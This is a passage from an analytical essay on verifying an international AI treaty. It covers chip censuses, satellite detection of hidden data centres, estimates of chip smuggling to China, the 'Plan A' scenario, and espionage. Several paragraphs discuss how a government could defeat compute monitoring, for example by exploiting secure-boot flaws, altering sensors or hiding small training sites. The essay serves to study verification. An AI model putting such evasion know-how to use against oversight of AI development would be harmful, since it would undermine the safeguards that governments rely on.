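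The type of government matters more for this search than for reading a power meter. Both sides could check many purchases against TSMC's records in Taiwan, but China also has its own AI chips, which Huawei designs and SMIC makes. To learn how many of these chips the companies had produced before the treaty, American inspectors would need records that the Chinese government could order the companies to falsify. A production manager who knew the true figures would be an important witness.

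China would have a different worry, because the same percentage error in counting chips misses more of them in a country that has more. At the end of 2025, China had computing power equal to roughly two million H100 chips. A 1 per cent error would miss the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s. In a country with seven times as much computing power, it would miss 140,000, enough for a very large data centre.

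### What remains out of sight

*How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. The paper estimates that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten secret sites with 100,000 chips each, though it doesn't mean that anyone is hiding the chips in one place.

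Satellites can find some of these sites, depending on their size:

| Size in H100-equivalents | What an observer could see |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power supply and cooling plant; difficult to conceal, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

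In one test, software that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller sites. Nobody had tried to disguise these buildings, so the software may do worse against a government that hides its sites.

Some proposed treaties would require finding much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes monitoring any cluster of more than 16 H100s and banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training used 40 per cent of that capacity, 100 H100s in a shipping container could reach the limit in about ten months. The resulting model would be far behind today's best, but training it would still have broken the treaty's limit. Insiders might not reveal such a small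 site either, because only a few people would need to work there.

Chip monitoring can also miss research that needs few chips, and many improvements in AI methods began with small experiments. Scher suggests reviewing the code for all declared training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team could then not exploit its discoveries on large monitored clusters, which would limit the damage but not reveal the team. Inspectors could also test declared models for unexplained improvements, but a government could keep its best model out of their reach.

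Tampering would be hard to detect even if a verifier knew where every chip was. A government might pay specialists to find a flaw in secure boot, alter a sensor, or substitute a different chip design at the factory. The instrument readings would then look normal, and the specialists who could reveal the tampering would have more to fear in a closed state than in an open one.

### What chip smuggling shows

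American export controls offer a rough test of how well governments can track chips today. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's.

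Epoch AI combined two methods. It added up alleged diversions, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach a middle estimate of 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers were selling the chips in China and how much each sold, which gave 700,000. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling is ever discovered. Epoch AI assumes about 25 per cent, but considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. It based that figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it does not measure how well anyone can find hidden chips.

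Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. In what resembled a small chip census, Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The comparison revealed a possible gap of 50,000 but not where those chips had gone, and nobody has proved in court that they reached China. Inspections can also fail. A broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI includes the order's 2,400 chips in its tally of alleged smuggling.

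Much of the other evidence came from people in the trade. The Wall Street Journal contacted 25 of more than 70 distributors it had identified, and a New York Times reporter spoke to 11 of nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Reselling the chips is legal in China, and dealers need customers, so they had good reason to talk. A government hiding chips for a secret project would not need to advertise. The smuggling estimates show that large numbers of chips can escape American records, but a state's hidden stockpile would probably be harder to investigate than they suggest.

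Smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Many may be in ordinary commercial data centres that China could declare if it joined a treaty. The number of chips it left undeclared would then matter more than the number smuggled in against American rules.

### The case for tolerating a hidden remainder

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that makes the most detailed case that a treaty could hold even if some chips stayed hidden. In its recommended "Plan A", the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides monitor. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

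The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could acquire 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate is for a case where China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carries out the plan competently. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so China could hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the project later.

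The upper end of that range is below the 3 per cent that Epoch AI thinks smugglers have already taken to China. The difference may be reasonable because China would be helping to enforce Plan A, whereas it has little reason to enforce American export controls. But the difference also shows how much the estimate depends on competent enforcement. "Unambiguous evidence" is a high standard, so the United States might have suspicions or a partial leak and still not know what China had hidden.

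The hidden project in the scenario has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 100 million working on declared AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to become dangerous. Plan A lets declared computing power grow but restricts improvements in algorithms, because algorithms can spread to a secret project while new chips, under the plan, cannot.

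Plan A still relies partly on people. By 2040 in the scenario, both governments are very confident that no covert project exists, partly because they have lie detectors more reliable than today's polygraphs and ways to monitor AI without exposing secrets. The AI Futures Project is less sure that a project of this size would come to light without these tools, but still thinks it very likely. Lie detectors would let a verifier learn from insiders who did not want to speak, so in a closed state they might work better than a whistleblower programme, if the state let the right people take the test.

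### Better algorithms

Critics of Plan A argue that a fixed number of chips becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one reader predicted that researchers would probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Restrictions on giant data centres would then offer little protection.

A simple calculation shows how much the speed of algorithmic improvement matters. Suppose 100 million chips were being used for declared AI research when a treaty began. The table shows how long it would take for better algorithms to let a hidden project do as much with its own chips as all 100 million did at the start.

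| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 500,000 hidden chips | 1.5 million hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 29 years | 23 years |
| 50 per cent | 13 years | 10 years |
| Twofold | 8 years | 6 years |
| Threefold | 5 years | 4 years |

By this crude measure, 500,000 hidden chips would take more than a decade only if algorithms improved by less than about 70 per cent a year. We cannot use the table to predict when a dangerous system would appear, because such a system might need more or less computing power than the declared research programme had at the start. But the table shows that a treaty cannot use the number of missing chips as a permanent measure of safety.

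There is some evidence that hidden projects would struggle to keep up. Scher cites research showing that several of the most important algorithmic advances help by different amounts at small and large scales. A small secret team might invent many methods without being able to tell which would work in a powerful model. This obstacle could disappear if AI systems learned to do most AI research themselves. Scher warns that a violator would then need chips but not human experts.

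The danger from hidden chips also depends on what the treaty does with declared chips. Under Plan A, the legal AI industry keeps growing, so 100,000 hidden chips would give a government little advantage. If a treaty instead halted AI development and dismantled most chips, the same 100,000 could put their owner ahead of everyone. A halt therefore needs better ways to find hidden chips than an agreement that allows controlled growth, and it relies more on insiders.

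Restricting research papers to trusted scientists could slow algorithmic progress, but it might also mean that hardware monitoring no longer reassures either side. A participant in the discussion pointed out that if Chinese and American officials worked in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an unusually efficient algorithm and could secretly run it on a few chips. Each would then depend on leaks, spies or the other's fear of losing control of the AI.

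### Spies in place of whistleblowers

National intelligence agencies could find some hidden chips even if nobody came forward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that governments could start looking for suspicious payments for chips and other data centre equipment in less than a year. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and leaves almost no other physical trace.

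These methods work better in open states than in closed ones. Investigators have found American data centres partly through building permits and company documents, which a closed state can keep secret. Foreign intelligence officers can also meet engineers more easily in San Francisco than in a city where cameras follow visitors and citizens must report suspected espionage. China destroyed a CIA network between 2010 and 2012, which shows how dangerous recruitment there can be. American companies screen staff and the United States prosecutes spies, but it cannot restrict foreign contacts as tightly as China does without changing how its technology industry works.

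Several US allies and partners host essential parts of the chip supply chain, so the United States may learn about Chinese purchases without recruiting anyone in China. It also has long experience with satellites and electronic surveillance. American intelligence may therefore compensate for much of China's secrecy about large purchases and buildings. It is less likely to uncover a small site full of Chinese-made chips, or sabotage that only a few specialists understand. A fair comparison of the two countries would need both governments' records of the agents they recruited and lost, which neither publishes.

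Advances in AI may make it even harder to run human sources in closed states than in open ones. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, suggests that counter-intelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources. A state that already collects more data on its residents would probably benefit more. According to the article, AI will also flood the world with false information and weaken the security of electronic communications, which would make trusted human sources more important.

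Baker and colleagues suggest that other countries could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, because each wants to catch the other. This works only if a government that finds a violation reveals it. It might keep quiet to protect a source or to use the information in private negotiations. Spying on AI laboratories also threatens lawful secrets, since an agent who can confirm a forbidden training run may be able to steal the model. Whistleblowers who answer a short list of agreed questions would pose less risk, but it is unclear whether anyone could protect them.

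### Tests that could settle the dispute

A full chip census would answer the largest open question, which is how many chips are missing. The United States and China could compare the output of every important factory with the chips inspectors found in each country, allowing for broken or scrapped chips. If only 20,000 were missing in China, the remaining danger would be much smaller than if a million were. The census would have to include SMIC's past production, and inspectors would need to check SMIC's records against its purchases of materials and machines. Otherwise a government could conceal chips by claiming that its factories had never made them.

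Baker and colleagues also call for pilot projects in which independent teams try to defeat the monitoring equipment. A useful trial would give the attackers several months, physical access and a budget comparable to a government's. It should also record how many people they needed. If every successful attack took 200 specialists, insiders could still offer some protection against tampering, but if three people could do it, the equipment would have to be secure without help from insiders.

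Interviews need a similar trial. Suppose 40 engineering teams agreed to take part, and 20 of them secretly ran an extra training job. If interviewers identified 15 of those 20 and wrongly accused only two honest teams, their judgments would be useful evidence. If they identified 11 and wrongly accused nine, they would be doing little better than guessing. Volunteers would not face prison or threats to their families, so a good result would show that interviewers can catch nervous liars but would leave open whether they can catch people under pressure from a security service. Running the trial in both countries would at least show whether interviewers from one can tell when people from the other are lying.

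Researchers could measure the danger from small hidden projects by giving a team 1,000 older chips and access only to published methods. After a year, they would compare its progress with that of the leading companies. If the team fell steadily behind, governments could tolerate more missing chips. If it kept pace, even a census that found 99.9 per cent of the world's chips would miss enough for a dangerous project. With 200 million chips in the world, the missing 0.1 per cent would be enough for 200 such teams.
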